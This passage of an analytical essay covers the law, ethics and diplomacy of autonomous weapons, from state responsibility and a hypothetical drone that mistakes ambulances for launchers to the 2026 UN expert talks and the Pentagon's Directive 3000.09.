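A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Malik and colleagues explain that international law treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, as the conduct of the state, so it doesn't matter whether a pilot, an analyst or software picked the target. The state must make reparation if the attack violated one of the state's obligations, such as the duty to take feasible precautions. A reasonable mistake after proper precautions may not violate any, which leaves some victims without a legal claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to make states pay for more of the harm they cause.

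States sometimes pay compensation without a legal duty to do so. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and murdered civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command. In 1996 it also agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Such payments help families but do not establish who made which mistake.

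Some of the Flight 655 families had already sued the US government and companies involved in building the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed their claims because the deaths had resulted from combat. Suppliers have a further defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). That case concerned a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about but the government didn't.

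These rules are American, but victims elsewhere face similar difficulties because states are often immune from claims in foreign courts and evidence about weapons is usually secret. The specification defence might be weaker for a neural network, because a government can specify an error rate without approving, or even knowing, which features the network uses to recognise a launcher.

### An ambulance and an untested update

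Suppose the supplier updates the drone's software to find more launchers hidden under covers. Nobody has tested the new version on vehicles from one region, where ambulances are box-shaped lorries with equipment on the roof, and it mistakes some of them for launchers. The drone flags an ambulance as a target. An operator has 20 seconds to stop the attack, but the red crescent is on the side facing away from the camera. The drone destroys the ambulance, killing the driver, a nurse and a patient.

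A small test, using photographs of 20 different ambulances, would almost certainly have revealed the new fault. If the new version flags 20 per cent of these ambulances, the chance that it would flag at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. If the old version flagged 1 per cent, the same test would have produced a false alarm only about 18 per cent of the time.

| Who | Possible fault | What could excuse them | What could make it a crime |
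|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not telling the army which regions the tests had left out | A clear warning | Knowing that the update would kill civilians |
| Tester | Approving the update without local pictures | Orders to install it before tests were possible | Hiding a fault in order to cause such deaths |
| Commander | Launching without asking what had changed | A false assurance that the tests were complete | Knowing that the drone would strike ambulances |
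| Operator | Failing to stop the attack | A picture that gave no sign of an ambulance | Recognising the ambulance and letting the attack continue |
| State | Inadequate testing and precautions | Having taken every feasible precaution | Courts try people for war crimes, not states, but the state may owe reparation |

The tester had time and a simple way to find the fault, so he deserves much of the blame unless someone overruled him. If the developer gave a clear warning, Sparrow himself would assign responsibility for the known limitation to those who used the drone anyway. The commander should have asked where the new version had been tried and how many false alarms it produced, though he did not need to understand the software. The operator deserves the least blame on these facts, but she would deserve more if she had seen the drone flag two ambulances that morning and told nobody.

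Perhaps the developer, the tester and the commander each assumed that someone else had handled local tests, in which case the tracing condition of meaningful human control is not met. Each of them could have asked, so all three are morally to blame. They would not be criminally guilty, though, because carelessness of this kind is not a war crime. The tester or the commander might still face punishment under military law for neglecting their duties, and the state would probably have failed to take feasible precautions.

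Once a report on the first strike identifies the vehicle as an ambulance, the army has reason to suspect the update. If the commander reads the report and keeps using the new version in that region, he is knowingly taking the risk. A second destroyed ambulance would be much harder to excuse, provided the army's records show which version was in use and who had read the report.

### Whom people blame

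The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a wider system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo cites her observation that pilots continued to be blamed for accidents even as automation took over more of the flying.

Experiments suggest that people also blame the machine. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen surveyed people in the United States, Japan and Germany using a scenario based on Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. If the public reacts the same way to a real killing, an army could escape some blame by stressing how autonomous its weapon was.

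In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz asked participants to judge a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to bomb a terrorist compound and endanger a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Seventy-two per cent of participants were comfortable judging the AI morally, and 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone. Those who were comfortable held machines and humans to the same standard, and more than 80 per cent thought the strike should go ahead. But they blamed machines and humans differently, apparently because they could more easily see the human pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

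These were reactions to short stories in which the machine made a deliberate choice. The drone that destroyed the ambulance only misclassified a vehicle, and a real inquiry would have evidence about the people involved.

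## The objection that no machine should choose to kill

Suppose a drone never mistook an ambulance for a launcher and an officer always answered for its strikes. Many people would still object to letting it choose whom to kill. Their objections would count against the weapon even if it caused fewer deaths than any alternative. Philosophers have tried to explain these objections by appealing to the victim's dignity, a soldier's reasons for killing and the respect that enemies owe one another.

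### Dignity and death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings when he called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in 2013. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) argues that machines should not hold power over life and death even if they can follow the laws of war. He applies this to enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an army to kill, as well as to civilians.

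Part of Heyns's case comes from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war implicitly require a person to deliberate before using lethal force. On Asaro's view, nobody has the authority to kill without deliberating, so nobody can give a machine that authority. Heyns infers that killing without such deliberation is arbitrary, and human-rights law forbids arbitrary killing. He compares it to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because doing so would violate the passengers' dignity. Heyns thinks the law was wrong partly because it settled hypothetical deaths in advance, as the programmers of an autonomous weapon do.

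Heyns also argues that a machine treats its victim as an object to destroy and removes any hope of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns concedes that people under attack in modern war often have no real chance of appealing to the attacker's humanity, but he says they have no chance at all when the attacker is a machine.

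Artillery is a hard case for this argument. A battery that shells a map square may kill soldiers whom no gunner has seen and who have no chance to plead for mercy. Heyns could answer that somebody decided to shell that square that morning, with the day's fighting in mind. He requires only that someone deliberate somewhere in the chain that leads to the attack, not that a human decide on every shot. But a commander who studies the box and then sends the drone into it for 40 minutes has deliberated too. Heyns's argument is therefore an objection to weapons that nobody meaningfully controls, but it leaves open how recent and how detailed the commander's thinking must be.

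Anyone who accepts the dignity argument should also reject anti-personnel mines, because a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps after the soldier who laid it has died. Most states have banned these mines, but mainly because they maimed so many civilians, so the ban is only weak evidence that governments accept the argument.

A soldier who kills with complete indifference offers his victim no more mercy than a drone would. Heyns replies that some people lack any sense of what a life is worth, whereas machines by their nature can never have it. That distinguishes the soldier from the drone, but it doesn't help the soldier's victim. If the chance of mercy is what matters, the objection depends on how often soldiers show mercy, and a soldier who can choose to spare someone the law allows him to kill can also choose to take revenge on someone it protects. An army could also program its drones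 to spare retreating vehicles, which would save the crews even if Heyns would not call it mercy.

Amanda Sharkey (2018) finds differing accounts of what "dignity" means, so it is hard to settle such cases by analysing the word. Another approach is to ask the people at risk. A bus driver in the box might well prefer a drone that wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000 to soldiers who wrongly attack one in 50. The writer Brian Williams made a similar argument about Pakistan's tribal areas, where he reported that civilians preferred drone strikes on al-Qaeda to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Those drones had human pilots, so the evidence concerns accuracy rather than autonomy.

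Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, calls this argument a red herring because the civilians did nothing to cause the war, and a choice between two ways of risking death is closer to coercion than to consent. He is right that their preference can't justify a strike. But it still matters when an army is going to attack anyway and must choose a weapon, because it is hard to see how overriding the driver's wishes would respect his dignity. Enemy soldiers have no reason to welcome a more accurate weapon, since it is more likely to kill them, so the dignity argument is harder to answer on their behalf than on the driver's.

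### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's sociopathic soldier obeys every rule without caring about the suffering he causes. Their second example is a racist who joins the army in a just war because the enemy belongs to a group he hates. He kills only lawful targets, yet most people feel that he acts wrongly. The three philosophers conclude that a soldier must follow the rules and also kill for the right reasons. The just war tradition has long demanded a right intention from rulers who go to war, and Christian writers since Augustine have demanded one from soldiers too. On most philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires. If a machine has neither, it can't kill for the right reasons.

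The example of the racist is poor evidence for this conclusion, because he acts for bad reasons while a machine has no reasons at all. Skerker and colleagues, who include two of the three people who devised the argument, accept that the argument "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would be grounds for replacing them with machines.

The sociopath is a closer match, but the unease he causes may come from doubt that a man unmoved by suffering will keep to the rules when nobody is watching. If years of testing removed that doubt, many would find him less objectionable. A hostage's parents would probably choose a sociopathic marksman who never misses over a kind one who sometimes does. Purves and his co-authors can accept that choice, because they claim only that a weapon's lack of right reasons always counts against it, and they allow that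 a large enough fall in mistakes could outweigh that lack.

Dombrovszki replies that the commander's intention may be enough. This fits artillery well, because whoever orders the fire has reasons for hitting that map square. It works for the drone only where the commander's reasons apply. If she sends it to destroy launchers because they threaten tomorrow's aircraft, her reason applies to every working launcher in the box, but not to a wrecked one with its crew lying wounded beside it. If the drone attacks that one, it kills people whom nobody had a reason to kill. The problem would be worse with a machine that weighed civilian deaths against military advantage by itself, because the commander would have left the reasons for each attack to software, which cannot have reasons.

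*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also considers the possibility that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons. It concludes that this would not be a good ground for preferring human troops, even ideal ones.

Purves and his co-authors object to a mine that picks its victims but not to a simple one. This has the awkward implication that a designer who added a sensor so that the mine would spare children would create a new moral reason against using it. It seems more natural to say that the sensor creates no such reason, because it only spares some of the people whom the soldier who laid the mine was prepared to kill.

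### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's argument about respect starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. Nagel holds that, even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must express an attitude to him as a person, not merely to the situation. A soldier who fires at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, but one who shoots the gunner's family to demoralise him is using them. If a machine chooses the target, nobody seems to take any attitude to the victim.

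Sparrow tests this objection against familiar weapons and finds it inconclusive. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know whom it will kill. When a soldier lays a mine, its victim is not yet determined. If these people can stand in the right relation to those they kill, so can a commander who launches an autonomous weapon, as long as the weapon is only a tool. He adds that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about mines.

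Sparrow then argues from convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on social convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots authorised to kill, and concludes that sending one expresses disrespect even if the commander is the real killer. He thinks this could justify a treaty that treats autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, but admits that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

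Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, reply that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. They think sending machines is consistent with respect if an army could permissibly send soldiers and the machines would kill fewer civilians. Skerker and colleagues add that poison gas, napalm and other weapons reputed to be evil in themselves cause gratuitous suffering, which a robot's bullet need not cause. This point does not answer the example of the corpse, where nobody suffers and the wrong lies entirely in what the act expresses. A better answer is that almost every culture condemns the abuse of corpses, while attitudes to autonomous weapons are new and may not last.

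Skerker and colleagues explain why killing by machine seems wrong by picturing soldiers on both sides as parties to a contract. Each soldier gives up the right not to be targeted and gains permission to target the other side. The soldiers grant this permission only to agents who can have duties, understand what a life is worth and show restraint. A client who lets an accountant read her papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive can't pass his power to negotiate to his seven-year-old daughter. In the same way, they argue, a soldier can't pass his permission to kill to a machine. A rifle doesn't raise this problem, because the soldier does the targeting.

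Like Sparrow's account, this one runs into difficulty because it depends on who does the targeting. If a gunner targets the unseen soldiers in a map square, a commander who orders the destruction of every launcher in the box can say that she targets their crews. The contract is also imaginary, so its terms are open to dispute. Soldiers might agree to face machines that were better than frightened men at accepting surrender. One of the paper's three authors does not share the feeling the paper is meant to explain, that death by robot is more horrible than death by terrorist.

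### Empty machines, crews and soldiers on foot

Heyns limits his argument to force against people. The other two arguments also do not apply when a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile or a drone destroys an unattended radar. All three apply to a drone that hunts soldiers on foot. It is harder to say what they imply for vehicles with people inside, which machines could still attack under the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people.

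Heyns's argument gives no reason to exempt a vehicle's crew, because he thinks people who die incidentally in a machine's attack are even more clearly reduced to objects than its intended targets. The right-reasons argument also covers crews, since it applies to any decision about life and death. Nagel's test is more favourable to the exemption, because a strike on a launcher is aimed at the thing that makes its crew dangerous, and the machine does not choose which people will live and which will die. But still nobody considers whether this particular crew should die. A better argument for the Red Cross's position is that vehicles are easier to identify than fighters.

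Suppose each air-defence vehicle in the box has a crew of three, each civilian vehicle carries two people, and every strike kills everyone inside. The drone hits 19 air-defence vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, killing 57 soldiers and 20 civilians. Human crews who destroyed the same 19 air-defence vehicles but wrongly attacked 20 civilian ones would kill 57 soldiers and 40 civilians. Using the drone therefore means 20 fewer civilian deaths, but a machine makes the choice to kill 77 people.

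Let x be the extra wrong of dying by a machine's choice instead of a person's, as a fraction of the badness of one civilian death. The drone is then the better choice only if 77x is less than 20, so x must be below about 0.26. With the classifier that wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles, the drone kills about 2 civilians and spares 38, while 59 people die by its choice, so the limit rises to about 0.64. Someone who weighs the two wrongs in this way and still rejects the drone with the better classifier must believe that this extra wrong is nearly two-thirds as bad as death itself, which few people would say about their own death.

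Most of the 77 are crew members. If the extra wrong arises only when a machine picks out people as people, x does not apply to anyone in the box, and the dignity argument does not apply to this drone. Heyns would reject the whole calculation because he holds that the right to life protects a dignified life and that saving lives does not outweigh dignity, but he would then have to explain to the 38 civilians why they should die for the sake of dignity.

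### The Martens clause

Sparrow's appeal to shared attitudes has a counterpart in law. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed a clause for cases the treaty did not cover. In the 1907 version, people in such cases remain protected by principles derived from established custom, "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". Additional Protocol I contains a similar clause.

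Lawyers disagree about the force of the Martens Clause. Some read it narrowly, as a reminder that custom still binds governments on matters that treaties don't cover. Others read it broadly, as meaning that the principles of humanity and the public conscience can forbid a weapon even when no other rule does. Human Rights Watch has used the clause to argue against fully autonomous weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but could not conclude that every use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful. That precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes the clause alone will ban a less destructive weapon.

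In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta connects the appeal to humanity with ubuntu, a southern African idea often summed up as "I am because we are". He also reports the objection that humanity is too vague a notion to rely on.

The public conscience need not be the same as majority opinion, so it is harder to measure than it might seem. In August 1945 a Gallup poll found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities, and few lawyers would treat that as evidence that the bombing was legal. Conscience suggests a considered moral judgement, whereas many people who answer a poll have thought about the question for less than a minute. Polls can still test factual claims about how people feel. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, describes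 an "almost universal repugnance" at machines deciding to kill.

### What people say about military AI

Earlier polls found widespread but far from universal opposition. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about a wider range of uses. They registered their plan before the survey, which Ipsos ran online in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

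| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Works with a person in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts autonomously | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

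In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, though the gap was smaller in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, ratings fell as the machine took over more of the decision, and the autonomous system rated lowest of the six in every country. But its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The article at one point incorrectly gives the midpoint as 3.5.

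People who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable to its military uses, and people more willing to use military force were also more favourable, though to a lesser extent. The survey also asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control and that autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Agreement with such statements had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where 0 means no connection), but it was more clearly linked to lower support for the autonomous lethal system (−0.17). This suggests that people who object on principle to machines that kill do not extend the objection to satellite analysis, which is consistent with the philosophical arguments.

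People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues predicted. They suggest that some may fear falling behind rival countries, or that people who see risks in AI may also tend to see it as important. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

The result for the autonomous system is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks. The question described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", which respondents may have pictured as tanks or incoming drones. The researchers expect that a question about an attacking weapon would have produced a stronger link with principled opposition. The survey also used only one example of each combination of lethality and automation, so some of the differences may come from the choice of examples. An average above 4 does not mean that most people approve. If 55 per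 cent of respondents chose 3 and 45 per cent chose 6, the average would be 4.35 although a majority thought the weapon inappropriate. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have direct experience of drone warfare.

Experiments show that opinions shift with the information people receive. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz varied what he told American respondents about autonomous weapons. They became more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. Jungherr and colleagues cite later work with similar findings. A 2025 study by DiGiuseppe and colleagues links support to competition with rivals and to what adversaries do, and a 2026 study by Horowitz and Maxey finds that some opponents object on moral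 grounds while others would change their minds if the weapons proved effective.

These findings count against the claim of almost universal repugnance. They are also a problem for Sparrow, because a convention that weakens when someone mentions the safety of troops is a less secure basis for a ban than the old and widespread convention against mutilating the dead. But they do not prove that people lack a principled objection. Someone may accept an autonomous weapon to save a platoon and still believe that it wrongs the people it kills, just as someone may lie to save a friend's life and still believe that lying is wrong. To find out, researchers would have to ask those who accept the weapon whether they think anything is wrong with using it.

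## The rules that states and suppliers have set

Public unease about machines that kill has not yet produced a treaty on them. Users of armed autonomous vehicles must currently follow the general law of war, their own government's policy and, occasionally, conditions in a supplier's contract. In 2026 governments agreed on what more specific rules might contain, but not on whether they would be binding.

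### Existing law and the duty to review weapons

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern every attack in war, whether a gunner or a drone selects the target. Bans on particular weapons also apply, so a drone armed with a blinding laser would be illegal however well it distinguished soldiers from civilians.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing an armed drone might approve it for fenced airfields but forbid it in towns. Each state reviews its own weapons, most publish little about the results, and no international body checks them. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy.

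The duty to review weapons dates from 1977, when a weapon usually stayed the same after passing its review. Software can change overnight, as it did with the update that made the drone mistake ambulances for launchers. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve, to consider when a tool that learns should trigger a review. A reasonable test is whether a change could affect what the weapon identifies, selects or attacks. Under that test, retraining a classifier would trigger a review, but replacing a battery usually wouldn't.

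Testing the drone properly after every retraining would take a lot of work. Suppose reviewers want 95 per cent confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. It would have to examine about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm, because if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no false alarms among n vehicles would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3,000. Even a drone with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail this test about one time in four.

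Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes only about 300 vehicles, but at a rate of 1 in 100, a third of the vehicles flagged in the box are civilian. An army that wanted the stricter assurance for ambulances alone would need pictures of 3,000 ambulances, more than many regions have. Testers also can't reuse the same pictures indefinitely, because engineers may fit the software to them.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

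The UN expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on its "elements of an instrument". The report it adopted on 4 September 2026 recommends these elements to governments but is not binding. Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, still calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough, which is fair because any of the convention's 128 parties could have blocked it. The elements cover the drone over the box. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record before adoption that a system choosing its own targets within a category falls under the definition.

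The table compares the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS with the outcome, as the chair and delegations described it during the final week and just afterwards.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No use of weapons that cannot comply with the law, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibitions based on existing law remain |
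| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Testing | People understand the weapon's abilities and limits, through tests and training | People can understand its use and expected effects; test details left for later |
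| Legal review | States "should" review new weapons and major modifications | Review of new weapons remains; review of modifications left for later |
| Accountability | People stay responsible, and states investigate incidents | People stay responsible, with less detail on national procedures |

The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. They would not ban the drone itself, because an army can use it lawfully at a fenced airfield. Sending it among the civilian vehicles in the box would probably be unlawful even without new rules.

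The testing measures in the December draft required states to ensure that operators and commanders understand the weapon. In den Bosch explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised version requires only that they be able to understand it. He had a point, since no government can guarantee that an officer understands a weapon. But a commander would satisfy the new wording even if he could have learned that a third of the flagged vehicles were civilian and never asked, which makes it weaker than the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

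### From "judgement and control" to "control and judgment"

The requirement no longer includes the phrase "context-appropriate". The last week's negotiating drafts instead addressed context in a separate paragraph on the factors people should consider, such as the operational setting and the weapon's characteristics. The order of the words "judgement" and "control" was also reversed. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, shows why delegations cared about the order.

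Israel argued that reading "human judgment and control" as a single idea can lead people to think that someone must supervise the weapon throughout its mission. Britain supported the new word order because armed forces also rely on controls that do not involve direct human action, such as limits built into a system. Norway was sceptical and called the change a major concession, and Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it might include control by the machine. The draft partly addressed Pakistan's concern by adding that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly".

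Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon operates. Singapore objected that this would be impossible for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal did not demand constant control. It said that people must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon if the law requires one during an attack.

Pakistan's delegate explained the disagreement most clearly, by distinguishing care in planning an attack from the capacity to make new decisions during it. If the law requires only care, a commander who planned diligently has complied, whatever the drone does next. If it requires capacity, a jammed drone fails the requirement as soon as a ceasefire or surrender calls for a new decision. The agreed phrase, "directly or indirectly", is vague enough that a government could defend the jammed drone by citing the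 limits its commander set before launch.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the specific measures, such as limits on area and duration, were duties or suggestions. Israel and Canada did not regard them as obligations. The Red Cross considered them a minimum and noted that they were already very general because they set no maximum area or time. It also wanted to restore a limit on the number of attacks, which the chair's new version had dropped from the December draft. Norway and Nigeria agreed. Norway thought that requiring reauthorisation after a few attacks was a practical way to keep a weapon's effects in line with what its commander intended.

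### What disappeared in the last days

Austria complained the following week that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The clearest example is a paragraph whose loss Austria, Brazil and Belgium had publicly regretted on 3 September. Austria said it dealt with "manufacturing and other issues", which matches the December draft's provision that states shall not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

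The loss matters most for exports, because a government that promises not to use an unlawful weapon has not promised to stop a company from selling one to somebody else. Armenia had also wanted the text to address transfers and the danger of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

Austria probably meant more than this one paragraph. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the week after adoption, France listed several missing elements:

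- legal reviews of modified systems
- limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters
- the technical characteristics of tests
- the practical side of accountability

The provision on mission parameters was still in the text on 4 September, when Türkiye commented on it a few hours before adoption, so it seems to have been removed or cut back that evening. It was one of the more useful provisions for the drone, since it would have stopped the software from enlarging its own search area. Panama also regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of guidance on applying judgement and control in practice.

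In a statement on how it understood the text, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. It interprets "must" in the text as describing only duties that each state already has. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

Türkiye's reading is hard to fault formally, because the report is not a treaty and the chair had adjusted several paragraphs to reflect states' differing obligations. But it leaves open what the existing rules require. The Red Cross also says that the human role follows from existing rules, but it concludes that those rules already oblige users to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in each attack. Two governments could therefore agree that the rules have not changed and still disagree about whether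 the jammed drone is lawful.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, where supporters of a treaty hoped to turn it into a mandate for negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 countries said so. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among them, just over half. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also described the September text as good enough to start from, though it did not reflect all the progress made.

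The convention works by consensus, so half was not enough. On 21 November the conference asked the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that governments put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is complete. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the Swiss law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026) stresses that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

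Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) saw two more years of delay. Both sides have a case, because the group must now draft an instrument rather than just formulate elements of one, but a state that dislikes the draft can still block it in 2028, and armies will go on buying drones in the meantime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but ThePrint reported that In den Bosch had said in March that governments would realistically miss that deadline.

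### Who wants what

The table summarises what governments sought from the next stage of the talks and the main reasons they gave.

| State | What it wanted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms and several more years of expert work | Existing law is enough, and technology and practice are changing quickly |
| Russia | More discussion and no new restrictions | Existing law applies fully, and states should choose their own forms of control |
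| China | A mandate that every party can accept | Rules should develop by consensus within the convention |
| India | More time, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements | States have different security needs and should not stigmatise new technology |
| United Kingdom | A mandate with broad support | The talks should preserve September's consensus |
| France | Negotiations if possible, but a compromise if not | Important legal and technical points remain open |
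| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly with non-binding parts | More of the same would not match the urgency |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a binding protocol | Talks without a clear aim will not settle the open issues (Austria) |

European states were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped lead the campaign for negotiations, while Britain and France gave more weight to keeping all states in the talks. China's position is also more complicated than its short statement suggests. In a 2022 paper, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but a weapon had to have all of several features to count, including that nobody could stop it after launch and that it could evolve beyond human expectations. The proposed ban would not cover the drone, which has a radio link and frozen software.

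The claim that existing law is enough is partly right. No government claims that autonomous weapons are exempt from the law of war, and a careless strike on a bus is already unlawful. But existing law gives programmers no threshold for how much doubt should stop an attack, and much careless targeting is not a war crime. A treaty that used only September's general wording would leave the same gaps. Definite rules, such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people, would add more.

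Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. Even if some do, that is a reason to permit those weapons where they reduce harm, and most treaty proposals would regulate such weapons without banning them.

Governments that want stricter rules can outvote the others in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, Perrin (2025) reports that a December 2024 resolution mentioning both prohibitions and regulations passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a new resolution, with 8 abstentions, and the United States joined the opponents. These resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show that a large majority wants the talks to produce results.

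That majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against leaving the convention, because competing forums might deepen divisions and exclude the states whose weapons matter most. A treaty without those states would still bind its members and might make the weapons harder to sell, but it would do little to protect civilians from Russian or American drones.

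Governments also have options between a full treaty and nothing, as a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. One example is the Swiss idea of combining binding and non-binding parts. A protocol might contain a few firm prohibitions, while the details of testing, which will soon be out of date, could go into guidance that experts revise every year or two.

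### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a person need not approve each attack. A commander's decision to launch a weapon into a well-understood area may be enough.

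Much of the directive's practical force comes from its procedure. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second. They must consider whether the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and whether it will end an engagement or prompt an operator for instructions if it can't stay within the intended time and area. The directive also calls for new tests when a system's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning. On this point American policy is more specific than anything the UN group could agree on.

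Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming drones
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

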